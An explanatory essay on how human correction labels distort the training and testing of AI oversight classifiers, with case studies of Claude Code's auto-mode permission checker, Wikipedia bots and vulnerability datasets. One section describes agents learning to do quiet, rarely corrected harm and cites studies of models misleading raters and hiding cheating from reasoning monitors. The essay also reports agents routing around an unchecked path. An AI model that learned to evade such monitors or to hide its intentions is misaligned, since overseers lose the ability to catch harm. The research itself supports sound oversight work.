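A correction may also come from a machine. Soon after ORES became available for Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer built PatruBOT, which automatically reverted every edit that scored above a chosen threshold. Confused editors asked the ORES team why ORES had rated their edits as bad. The community reviewed the bot's work, decided it made too many mistakes, and had an administrator block it. Halfaker and Geiger report that a successor, SeroBOT, uses a stricter threshold.

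A revert by such a bot adds no information about the edit, because it only repeats the classifier's score. It may also be wrong. With a threshold low enough to catch 75% of damaging edits, about 22% of the edits that ORES flagged on English Wikipedia were damaging. If a bot reverted everything above that threshold, about 78% of its "harmful" labels would be false. A new model trained on those labels would learn to imitate the old threshold, and it would score well on a test that used the same reverts as the correct answers.

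The newer Wikipedia model's developers removed bots' edits from the data, but that does not solve this problem, because people made the affected edits and bots only reverted them.

The problem is subtler in AI code review. In Cursor, for example, an AI agent can automatically fix the bugs reported by Bugbot, Cursor's AI code reviewer. If another AI wrote the original code, the whole correction may happen without a person noticing, and the label is then based on one model's review of another model's work.

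An AI reviewer can check every change, and it does not tire over a long session, as Anthropic's testers seemed to. Its correction probability may therefore vary less with the time of day or the length of the work. A team can also measure that probability by giving the reviewer changes with known faults, which is harder with thousands of users.

The two models may miss the same problems. Suppose both tend to overlook missing permission checks. The first model writes code without one, the second doesn't correct it, and the code gets the label "safe". A classifier trained on these labels would learn to miss the problem too. OpenAI already watches for a related risk by checking whether its AI reviewer is less strict with code written by Codex.

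Automatic fixes can also distort the resolution rate, the share of Bugbot's reports that programmers fix. A person who thinks a report is wrong will usually ignore it, but an agent told to fix every report may change harmless code, and the report will count as resolved. The rate could then approach 100% even if Bugbot's reports were no more accurate than before. Requiring a person to approve each fix would give some protection, but only if that person checked whether the bug was real.

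### Training a model to satisfy the classifier

A classifier can change its future labels by influencing people and tools. Developers can also use its score to change the AI system itself, for example by penalising an agent during training whenever the classifier gives an action a high score.

In the earlier example, quiet actions were harmful more often than visible ones but scored only 0.025, against 0.12. An agent that can do the same job either way would reduce its expected penalty by 79% by switching from visible to quiet actions. Its harmful actions would rise from 200 to 500 per 1,000.

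Training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, even if the agent doesn't understand the classifier or intend to deceive anyone. If the classifier can distinguish the harmful and harmless versions of a task, the penalty can teach the agent to avoid the harmful one. But if people rarely correct a kind of harm, the penalty for it is small, and the agent may come to cause it more often.

Experiments with other kinds of oversight have produced similar results. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human approval could make a model better at convincing people its wrong answers were right, without making it better at the task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning for signs of cheating. With enough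 of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

The two experiments show that a model can learn to satisfy an imperfect judge while the behaviour the judge was meant to prevent continues. Neither experiment used a classifier trained on later corrections, so they do not show how large the effect would be with such a classifier.

Milder forms of optimisation carry some of the same risk. A company might test ten versions of an agent and release the one that the classifier flags least. If the versions differ mainly in how visible their mistakes are, the company will pick the one whose mistakes are hardest to see. Users will then make fewer corrections, and a classifier retrained on those corrections will rate the new agent as even safer.

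## What label errors do to training and to test scores

Wrong labels can make a classifier worse and its test score misleading. In some studies of bug prediction, classifiers trained on noisy labels did about as well as those trained on cleaner ones, while in others they found far fewer faults. Errors in test labels are the bigger worry, because they can make a good classifier look bad or a bad one look good, and this can't be detected from the score alone. The score also depends on the choice of test cases, and published miss rates for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode range from 6% to 81%.

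### Two perfect classifiers

In the running example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 200 of them harmful. People later correct 50 of the harmful actions and 50 harmless ones. Suppose one classifier flags exactly the 200 harmful actions, and another flags exactly the 100 actions that people corrected.

| | Perfect harm detector | Perfect predictor of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, measured with correction labels | 25% | 100% |
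| Recall, measured with correction labels | 50% | 100% |
| True precision | 100% | 50% |
| True recall | 100% | 25% |

The harm detector flags 150 harmful actions that nobody corrected, which the test counts as false alarms. It also passes the 50 harmless actions that people corrected, which the test counts as misses. A team that relied on the scores would choose the predictor of corrections, which finds only 50 of the 200 harmful actions. Testing on ten times as many actions would give the same percentages.

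Label errors can also make a useless classifier look better than it is. Herbold and colleagues give an example of 100 files where 25 are defective but 50 are labeled defective. A classifier that flags every file has a true precision of 25%, but its measured precision is 50%.

### When the errors are random

Some measures hold up better than precision and recall. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, worked out how label errors change it:

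measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

Here a is the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong, and b is the share of "safe" labels that are wrong. The formula assumes that the errors don't depend on the classifier's input features.

The formula follows from comparing one case labelled "harmful" with one labelled "safe". With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both labels are right, and the classifier's ranking matches them with probability equal to its true AUC. With probability ab, both labels are wrong, and the ranking matches them only when it is incorrect. In all other pairs, the two cases are both harmful or both harmless, and the ranking matches the labels half the time. Adding these match rates, each weighted by the probability of that kind of pair, gives the formula.

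In the running example, a is 50/100, or 0.5, and b is 150/9,900, or about 0.015. The perfect harm detector would therefore have a measured score of 0.485 × 1 + 0.258, or about 0.74.

Random errors of this kind don't change which of two classifiers scores higher, but they shrink the difference. True AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 would come out as about 0.69 and 0.65, so a team would need a much larger test set to tell the classifiers apart. Menon and colleagues found that the balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, behaves the same way. They also showed that it is essentially the only measure of its kind for which a team can choose the best threshold without knowing how often the labels are wrong. To find the threshold that gives 90% precision, for example, a team has to estimate the error rates first.

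The formula also implies that if the errors were random, no classifier's expected measured AUC could exceed 1 − (a + b)/2, which is 0.74 in the example. The perfect predictor of corrections has a measured AUC of 1.00, although its true AUC is only 0.62. It can exceed the limit only because its inputs somehow reveal which actions people will correct. If a team has estimated a and b by rereading some cases, a measured AUC well above the limit suggests that the classifier has learned people's habits of correcting as well as, or instead of, what is harmful.

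Errors in correction labels usually depend on the classifier's input, because people notice some kinds of harm much more easily than others. No general formula can remove the effect of such errors from the score. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) uses imperfect labels to estimate the best achievable scores, but it excludes errors that vary arbitrarily from case to case because handling them would require further assumptions.

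### Why more data helps with some errors and not others

Suppose an agent makes many harmful deletions, and people correct a random 60% of them. A classifier trained on 100 of these deletions will estimate the correction rate to within about 10 percentage points, and one trained on 10,000 to within about one. Because the corrections are random, even a very capable classifier can't learn to predict which deletions were corrected, although it may memorise individual wrong labels. It gives every deletion a score of about 0.6 and, with a threshold of 0.5, flags them all.

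Now suppose that 60% of the deletions happen by day, when engineers are watching and correct every one, and 40% happen at night, when nobody corrects any. A simple classifier that doesn't use the time of day still scores every deletion at 0.6 and flags them all. A more capable one learns that only daytime deletions get corrected, so it scores the night-time deletions at 0 and misses 40% of the harm. Training it on more data labelled the same way reinforces this error.

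A test set with the same flaw would hide the problem. Both classifiers would have a measured recall of 100%, but measured precision would be 60% for the simple one and 100% for the capable one. The team would conclude that the extra capability had helped.

### How much wrong training labels hurt

Herbold and colleagues tested the effect on 203 releases of Apache projects. For each release, they trained a simple statistical classifier on the other projects, once with labels from SZZ and the six-month window and once with the most accurate labels they could produce. They estimated whether each version's predictions could save money compared with checking every file or checking none. The table gives the percentage of releases for which the predictions could not save money.

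| Training labels | Test labels | With all 4,198 features | With basic code measurements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | Most accurate | 42.4% | 50.7% |
| SZZ | Most accurate | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| SZZ | SZZ | 72.4% | 78.3% |

The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant, so the wrong training labels did no measurable harm. The last two rows show the same classifiers scored against different test labels. With the SZZ labels, they look useless for about three quarters of releases instead of fewer than half. The change in the underlying cost estimates was statistically significant, but Herbold and colleagues class it as small.

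This result is only partly reassuring about training. The classifier did poorly even with the best labels, so label errors could not make it much worse. It was also too simple to learn complicated patterns in the errors, which a large language model might learn.

Fan and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Mislabeled Changes by SZZ on Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, found that the effect of label errors depends on which version of SZZ produced the labels. They trained models on 126,526 changes from ten Apache projects, using labels from four versions, and took the models trained on RA-SZZ's labels as the baseline. Errors by the original SZZ and MA-SZZ did not considerably reduce performance on any of four measures, while errors by AG-SZZ reduced it by 1% to 5% on average. But even with the original SZZ's labels, programmers using the predictions would waste 9% to 10% more inspection effort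 on code without bugs.

But RA-SZZ also makes many mistakes. Like the other versions, it cannot trace a fix that only adds lines, so all four sets of labels omit many of the same bugs. The comparison shows that the differences between the versions have little effect on prediction, but it does not show how much their shared errors matter.

In *Sample size vs. bias in defect prediction*, Rahman, Posnett and colleagues (2013) concluded that a larger sample generally helps a bug predictor more than bias in the sample hurts it. That is plausible when the bias concerns something unrelated to the code, such as which programmer closed the bug report. A larger sample would not help with the night-time deletions, because the classifier would learn the wrong rule more firmly.

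The choice of measure also affects how harmful label errors appear. Tantithamthavorn (2017) found that mislabelled bug reports did not affect the precision of defect prediction models, and suggested that researchers can rely on the predictions of models trained on noisy data. But precision describes only the cases that a model flags. When Falessi and colleagues trained classifiers on labels that omitted bugs not yet discovered, precision hardly changed, but recall fell by about 90%. Recall is usually more important than precision for an oversight classifier.

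The only errors in Falessi and colleagues' labels were defective code labelled "clean". The SZZ labels that Herbold and colleagues used had errors in both directions. Clean files wrongly marked as defective partly offset the defective files that were missed, so the overall share of defective files changed less. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since a classifier trained on too few positive examples tends to flag too little. Correction labels for AI outputs are probably more like Falessi and colleagues' labels when harm goes unnoticed, but not when people often correct harmless work.

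### A matched comparison with coding agents

A recent experiment tested how label errors affect a modern language model. SWE-Gym is a collection of programming tasks for training coding agents. Each task pairs a reported problem with the tests that accompanied the human fix. The agent doesn't see the tests and earns a reward only if its solution passes them. The label on each solution therefore depends on a later correction, but it trains the agent rather than a classifier.

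Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used two AI models to audit the tests for 2,001 coding tasks. To flag a test as too strict, a model had to write a reasonable alternative solution and show that the test rejected it. The audit found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejected correct solutions. For example, one test called an internal function that the problem description never mentioned. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements without knowing the audit's verdicts, and agreed with it on 33.

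The researchers then trained the same nine-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks, including one from the original collection and one from the audited tasks with the same mix of difficulty. Over three runs each, the models trained on audited tasks scored an average of 2.4 percentage points higher on one benchmark and 2.7 points higher on another. The two sets shared 314 tasks, so the gain came from replacing 198 tasks.

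A cheaper filter, which dropped every task that the untrained model never solved, produced no such gain. Those tasks were the most likely to be faulty. 74% had a test that rejected correct solutions, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. But the model learns by comparing eight attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when all eight fail. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved harmed training, because they rewarded solutions that happened to match an unstated detail. They supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts that the model learned from, with or without the filter.

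The labels also had errors in the other direction, as about 26% of the solutions that passed the tests were wrong. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these wrong solutions did not noticeably change the trained model's scores. This result does not show what would happen if the tests caught them all.

These results give some reason to expect that cleaner labels would also improve an oversight classifier, but the size of the gain may differ. A classifier learns from every example, including those it always gets wrong, so errors that were harmless in this experiment could still harm its training.

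### PrimeVul and the fall from 68% to 3%

The best-known example of a misleading test score comes from vulnerability detection. Ding and colleagues found that StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter model, had an F1 score of 68.26% on Big-Vul but 3.09% on PrimeVul, their more carefully labeled dataset. Most of the functions labeled "vulnerable" in Big-Vul aren't vulnerable, but the datasets also differ in other ways, so label errors may not explain the whole gap.

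| | Big-Vul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| "Vulnerable" labels that are right | 25% | 86% to 92% |
| Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in the training data | 12.7% | 0% |
| How the functions are split into training and test sets | Without regard to date | By date |

A model can classify a copied function correctly by remembering it, but exact copies probably explain only a small part of the fall. If the model found 68% of the vulnerable functions, including every copied one, removing the copies would lower that share to about 63%. Near-copies, which are harder to count, could explain more of it.

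A random split can also help the model by putting the repaired version of a function in the training set and the faulty version in the test set. Splitting by date prevents this.

Only about 3% of the functions in PrimeVul are vulnerable, which makes a high F1 score harder to reach because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Ding and colleagues changed more than one factor at once, so their figures can't be used to work out how much of the 65-point fall came from label errors. But the score on Big-Vul was a very poor guide to performance on cleaner data.

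Ding and colleagues also gave models pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. GPT-4 did no better than guessing, even when asked to reason step by step. This test is useful because a model can't pass it by recognising the project or the general topic of the code. Ding and colleagues recommend reporting how many vulnerabilities a detector misses when it raises false alarms on at most 0.5% of safe functions, since a detector with a good F1 score may still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

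These results date from 2024. Models available in late 2026 are far better at judging code, but their scores still depend heavily on the labels.

### Checking the labels again for AI code reviewers

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated an earlier study in which language models judged whether short programs were correct. The original study found that models rejected many more correct programs when asked to explain each problem and propose a fix. Given that instruction, its models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled "correct", while six newer models, scored the same way, rejected 20.3%.

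Farrag then examined the labels. For one of the benchmarks, the released test code defined its checks but never ran them. The same benchmark listed 533 pairs of programs but only 91 distinct tasks, so a single wrong label could count against a model several times. Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed an audit, but further checks found faults in 79 of the remaining programs labeled "correct". When scored against the corrected labels, the models had wrongly rejected only 5.9% of correct programs.

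The corrections also shrank the effect the study was designed to measure. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate by 5.4 percentage points before the last round of corrections and by 2.2 points after it. Label errors had therefore distorted a comparison between two instructions, as well as the models' overall scores.

The 5.9% figure is probably somewhat too low because, in the last round, Farrag looked for faults only in the programs that the models had rejected. This check could show that a rejection counted as false was correct, but it could not find faulty programs that every model had accepted.

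*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) avoided this bias by rechecking every label. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 60 had failed stricter tests based on the official fix. The recheck reversed 11 labels. Eight went from "wrong" to "correct", mostly because the test required a detail of the official fix, such as a function name, that the problem description did not mention. Three went the other way because the code failed on inputs that no test covered.

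With the new labels, every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes, even at its highest effort setting. Farrag's models accepted only about 1% of faulty programs, but those programs were short exercises with planted bugs. The changes here were real and had already passed one set of tests.

Even the 45% depends on what counts as wrong. For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the problem description may not have required the behaviour that the strict test checked. The main finding, that harder work catches more wrong changes, was statistically supported for two of the three models on the full set. It was not supported for any model when Shen and colleagues excluded those 32 changes, although the smaller sample also made an effect harder to detect.

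Both studies involve a label taken from a reference solution, and labels taken from later corrections have the same problem. A fix shows one acceptable result, so a classifier that accepts a different but equally good result will score lower if the test treats the fix as the only right answer.

### Seven miss rates for one classifier

The published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode vary mostly because the tests cover different kinds of danger. Anthropic and outside researchers have tested it on real, invented and planted actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated those tasks on a later version of auto mode.

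| Dangerous or unauthorised actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks invented by the safety company Apollo Research | 7% |
| 1,053 commands planted in the study of paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that someone denied or flagged | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, later version | 54% |
| Ambiguous tasks, April 2026, only actions that the classifier saw | 70.3% |
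| Ambiguous tasks, April 2026, all actions | 81.0% |

Apollo Research gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on a mixture of those attacks and others that Anthropic had not seen. The 7% is therefore low partly because the test included attacks Anthropic had already used to improve the classifier. The unseen attacks give better evidence, and the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. Anthropic also cautions against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use.

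The 17% miss rate is the only figure based on real corrections, but it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The test therefore can't distinguish a classifier that misses one dangerous action in ten from one that misses three in ten. Narrowing the interval to about three percentage points either side would take around 600 cases.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is calculated as if the 52 cases were a random sample of all dangerous actions, but they include only those that someone noticed. Suppose that people notice a quarter of dangerous actions, and that the classifier misses 17% of those and half of the rest, which are less obvious. Its true miss rate would be about 42%, well outside the interval. Collecting more cases in the same way would narrow the interval around 17% without bringing it closer to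 42%.

OpenAI says its monitor flagged everything that employees had reported. This result has the same limit, because it shows 100% recall only on the problems that people noticed.

### The stress test with ambiguous tasks

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the limits are not. The tasks involve cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up files or branches. An answer key lists exactly which items the agent may change. The agent took 253 actions that changed something.

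The classifier never saw 36.8% of these actions, because auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without a check. For example, when the usual command for cleaning up files was unavailable, the agent often edited the project's records directly and got the same result. The miss rate is 70.3% for the actions the classifier saw, and the unchecked edits raise it to 81.0% overall. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it saw.

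Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to a difference in workload, and don't see the results as contradictory. Their test measures how auto mode handles unclear requests, but not how common such requests are. If one in ten dangerous actions came from requests like these, and auto mode missed 81% of those and 17% of the rest, it would miss about 23% overall.

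The later test also suggests that much of the failure comes from information missing from the requests. Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Their checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that the answer key did not allow. Of these 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the checker had no way to know that.

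When the researchers added the missing rule to each request and resubmitted the recorded actions, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers blocked fewer permitted actions. A score based on unstated rules measures caution about ambiguity more than the ability to recognise a forbidden action. It is still reasonable to expect a checker to stop when the limits are unclear, since a careful colleague might have asked whose files to delete.

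The 54% miss rate for Claude Code is also imprecise, since it comes from 13 misses among 24 actions. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions, the classifier missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

A classifier's miss rate can also fall because it blocks more actions overall, including permitted ones. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to one. But the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the second, more careful stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

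### Comparing only the sessions that raised a flag

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval found severe harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. A weakness of this comparison is that the rates are shares of the sessions Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

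Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain severe harm. The safety systems flag all the harmful sessions and some harmless ones.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with severe harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Severe harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The percentages match Anthropic's, although the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the safety systems often flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous command, since those sessions would contain an alarming attempt but no damage. The opposite bias could hide part of auto mode's advantage. To settle this, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions each mode had and how many of them the systems flagged, and to check a random sample of the unflagged sessions.

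The study of paid testers doesn't have this problem, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 commands. That makes it better evidence that the classifier catches more than a typical person does, at least when the danger is plain from the command itself.

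## Ways to reduce the errors

Correction labels go wrong for several reasons, so no single remedy fixes them all. Rereading the corrected outputs removes false "harmful" labels with little work. Finding harm that nobody corrected takes more work, because someone has to inspect uncorrected outputs too. A random audit is the most dependable way to do this, and using a classifier's scores can halve the work. Statistical cleaning takes less work, but it can't recover harm that people consistently miss.

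### Audit a random sample of uncorrected outputs

In the running example, people left 9,900 actions uncorrected, and 150 of them were harmful. If experts read a random sample of 1,000 of the 9,900, they should find about 15 harmful actions. The 95% interval around 15 in 1,000 runs from about 0.9% to 2.5%, which puts the number of uncorrected harmful actions between roughly 90 and 245. Since people corrected 50 harmful actions, the probability that they correct a harmful action is between about 17% and 36%.

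At three minutes per action, the audit takes 50 hours, and nearly all of that goes on harmless actions. The team can do better by reading more of the actions that an existing classifier scores as risky. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring uncorrected actions contain 120 of the 150 harmful ones. Experts read 400 of these and 600 of the other 8,900, and find about 48 harmful actions in the first group and two in the second. Each action they read stands for 2.5 actions in the first group (1,000/400) and about 14.8 in the second (8,900/600):

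48 × 2.5 + 2 × 14.8 ≈ 150

The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, falls from about 36 to 24. A purely random sample would need about 2,000 actions to be as precise.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tested this approach on 1.7 million comments from news sites. A simple keyword filter classified nearly 95% of them correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. Sampling by score reduced the labelling needed to measure this by up to half, but gave no reduction when the settings were poorly chosen. A bad scoring model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still decide which comments are toxic. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), drawing 60 texts from each of ten score bands cut the spread of a recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

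*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes audits like this that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year. An item's chance of being selected rises with its views and its risk score, with a small constant added so that even the lowest-scoring items can be chosen. For the same number of labels, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. The measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is further evidence that reports are a poor guide to how much harm occurs.

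Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A violation found among the low-scoring items then represents so many others that finding just one by chance can change the estimate substantially.

Pinterest uses a language model to label the samples, which cuts the cost by more than 90%. But when harm is rare, the model's false alarms can swamp the real cases:

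measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here r is the labeller's recall and f is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. With r at 90% and f at 1%, an audit of the running example would produce an estimate of about 232 hidden harmful actions instead of 150. The team can recover the true rate by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing the result by r − f, but people have to relabel part of the sample to estimate r and f.

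An audit can't find harm that the auditors fail to recognise, and it is a poor way to look for rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a random sample of 1,000 actions has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

### Plant known faults

A team can measure the correction probability directly by planting harmful outputs and counting how many of them people catch. Anthropic did this with its 1,053 paid testers. It changed only the text of the permission prompt, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. If people catch 50 of 200 planted actions, the correction probability is about 25%, with an interval of roughly 20% to 31%. Planting visible and quiet harms separately gives a figure for each. Planting outputs takes less reading than an audit because every planted case is informative, but it produces no labels for real outputs.

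Results from planted faults are useful only if those faults are as hard to spot as real ones, and they are often easier. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked 12 language models to review code that describes computer hardware. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, most of them written by other language models, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A planted bug usually changed one visible symbol, whereas a language model's mistake sits inside code that looks right. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that fuzzers, programs that test software with many generated inputs, also found planted bugs faster than natural ones.

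Planted faults can also be too hard. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors tested each bug on an AI reviewer and were asked to keep only those it missed at least one time in three. People found these bugs harder to catch than natural ones. But somebody had already caught the natural bugs in the comparison, so those were probably easier to catch than the average natural bug.

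A team that models its planted faults on past corrections will plant the kinds of fault people notice, and will therefore overestimate the probability that a fault gets corrected. *PyResBugs* (2025), a collection of 5,007 bugs that survived into released Python software, makes a similar point about testing. Before release, developers fix the faults that tests reveal, so those faults don't represent the ones that remain.

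The realism of a planted fault also depends on its location, the conditions that trigger it and the way the program then fails, as well as on the altered line (*Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, 2026). *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates planted bugs in machine-learning code from 1 to 5 for realism. The lowest-rated bugs are obvious sabotage with a made-up comment to justify it, while the highest-rated resemble honest mistakes, such as returning the order of the predictions instead of their ranks. An agent's developers could rate planted actions in the same way and use only the most realistic, but they would still learn nothing about harms that nobody thought to plant.

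### Compare two reporting channels

If a company collects reports in two separate ways, the overlap between them can show how much both have missed. Suppose users report 40 harmful actions, a security team finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. Users reported a third of the cases that the security team found. If they also reported a third of all harmful actions, their 40 reports imply a total of 120:

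N = n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of cases from each channel, and m is the number in both. The two lists contain 60 different cases, so another 60 are still hidden. The calculation takes almost no work if the company already keeps both lists.

The method works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose there are another 120 harmful actions of a kind that neither users nor the security team can see. The lists stay the same and the estimate is still 120, although the true total is 240. If users mostly report broken files and the security team mostly finds data leaks, the lists overlap little and the estimate is too high. Simulations in *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) show significant bias when the lists are not independent. Failing to match records of the same case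 also inflates the estimate. Missing five of the ten shared cases would double it to 240.

A random sample solves the independence problem, because chance alone determines which cases it includes. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 confirmed recurrences. Staff then read the records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 19 of which were not among the confirmed reports. Scaling those 19 up to all patients without a confirmed report gives about 97 more cases, for a total of about 161, with an interval of 130 to 204. The hospital reports had therefore caught about 40% of recurrences. The random sample alone would have given nearly the same total, but with a wider interval of 118 to 210.

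The random audit of AI outputs can serve as this second channel. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives a formula that divides the number of newly found cases by the share sampled, then adds the number of known cases. In the running example, that is 50 + 15/0.101, or about 199. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends telling people they were selected only after the reporting period closes, so that knowing can't affect whether they report. An AI company should likewise draw its sample after users have had time to complain, since a visible audit of a session might prompt a correction.

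### Treat a correction as a reason to look

Many corrections concern harmless outputs, so a team can reread each corrected output and judge it against a written standard. In the running example, rereading the 100 corrected actions takes about five hours and removes the 50 false "harmful" labels, but it doesn't find the 150 harmful actions that nobody corrected.

Sheahan used worsening mood to choose ChatGPT conversations for closer inspection. Anthropic had a model regrade flagged coding sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured severity, from overwriting a scratch file (0) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Separate scores are useful because deleting a database on request does as much damage as deleting it by mistake, but a classifier should learn different things from the two cases.

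Judges who know that a user complained may look harder for a fault, so the team should mix corrected and uncorrected outputs and hide which is which. The standard also has to cover unclear cases, such as a function that is dangerous only because of the code that calls it. Otherwise, judges will disagree as much as the auditors of vulnerability datasets did.

An AI judge saves experts time but tends to find too many faults. In Mahmud's tests, the 12 models rejected correct hardware code 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Even the best model rejected 1.8% of correct code. At that rate, a judge reading the 1,000 sampled actions in the running example would wrongly flag about 18 harmless ones, more than the 15 harmful actions in the sample. Experts would have to check the 30 or so flagged actions, but that is much quicker than reading all 1,000. They should also check a few of the actions the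 judge passed.

The prompt also affects accuracy. When Mahmud told the models to trace the code and give their reasons before their verdict, three of the weaker ones became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because all five answers were identical in at least 93% of cases. The models' mistakes were consistent, so repetition couldn't average them out.

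### Check labels by running the code

A stronger test of a "harmful" label is to try to cause the harm in a safe copy of the system. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) applied this test to all 35,849 functions labelled "vulnerable" in three widely used datasets. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, rebuilt each program as it was just before and just after the security fix. The agent worked out what the flaw might be, wrote inputs intended to trigger it, and revised them when they failed to reach the suspect code. It then ran the same input on both versions and recorded the results.

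To confirm a label, the agent had to produce a real fault and trace it to the labelled function. Failing to cause a fault could mean only that the agent had tried the wrong inputs, so a rejection had to pass seven checks, including proof that the disputed lines ran and that the tools could have detected the suspected fault. The agent also had to explain from the source code why the function was not to blame. The table gives the results as percentages of each dataset's "vulnerable" labels.

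| Outcome | Big-Vul | DiverseVul | PrimeVul | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5 | 55.7 | 92.2 | 57.2 |
| Rejected | 43.4 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 19.0 |
| Tested but undecided | 13.6 | 32.3 | 6.2 | 22.3 |
| Could not be tested | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

For example, a fix to the compression library Zstandard changed four functions, and Big-Vul labelled all four "vulnerable". The agent made one of them write past the end of a buffer. The other three were labelled wrongly, because the fix had only added debugging messages to them.

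The datasets also have conflicting labels. Ignoring comments and spacing, Zhang and Chen found that 2,707 of the 25,807 distinct "vulnerable" functions, about 10%, were also labeled "non-vulnerable" somewhere. Most of these conflicts were between datasets, so a classifier trained on the merged datasets would be trained on contradictory labels.

The two researchers judged 581 of the agent's cases without seeing its verdicts. Depending on the dataset, they agreed with 90% to 92% of its confirmations and 93% to 99% of its rejections. On 92 Big-Vul functions that Risse and colleagues had also judged, the agent agreed with them 77% of the time, about as often as two teams of human auditors agreed with each other. In most of the disagreements, the agent confirmed a function that Risse and colleagues considered secure. The agent confirmed a function if it had any real defect, so a confirmed function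 may not contain the defect that the fix repaired.

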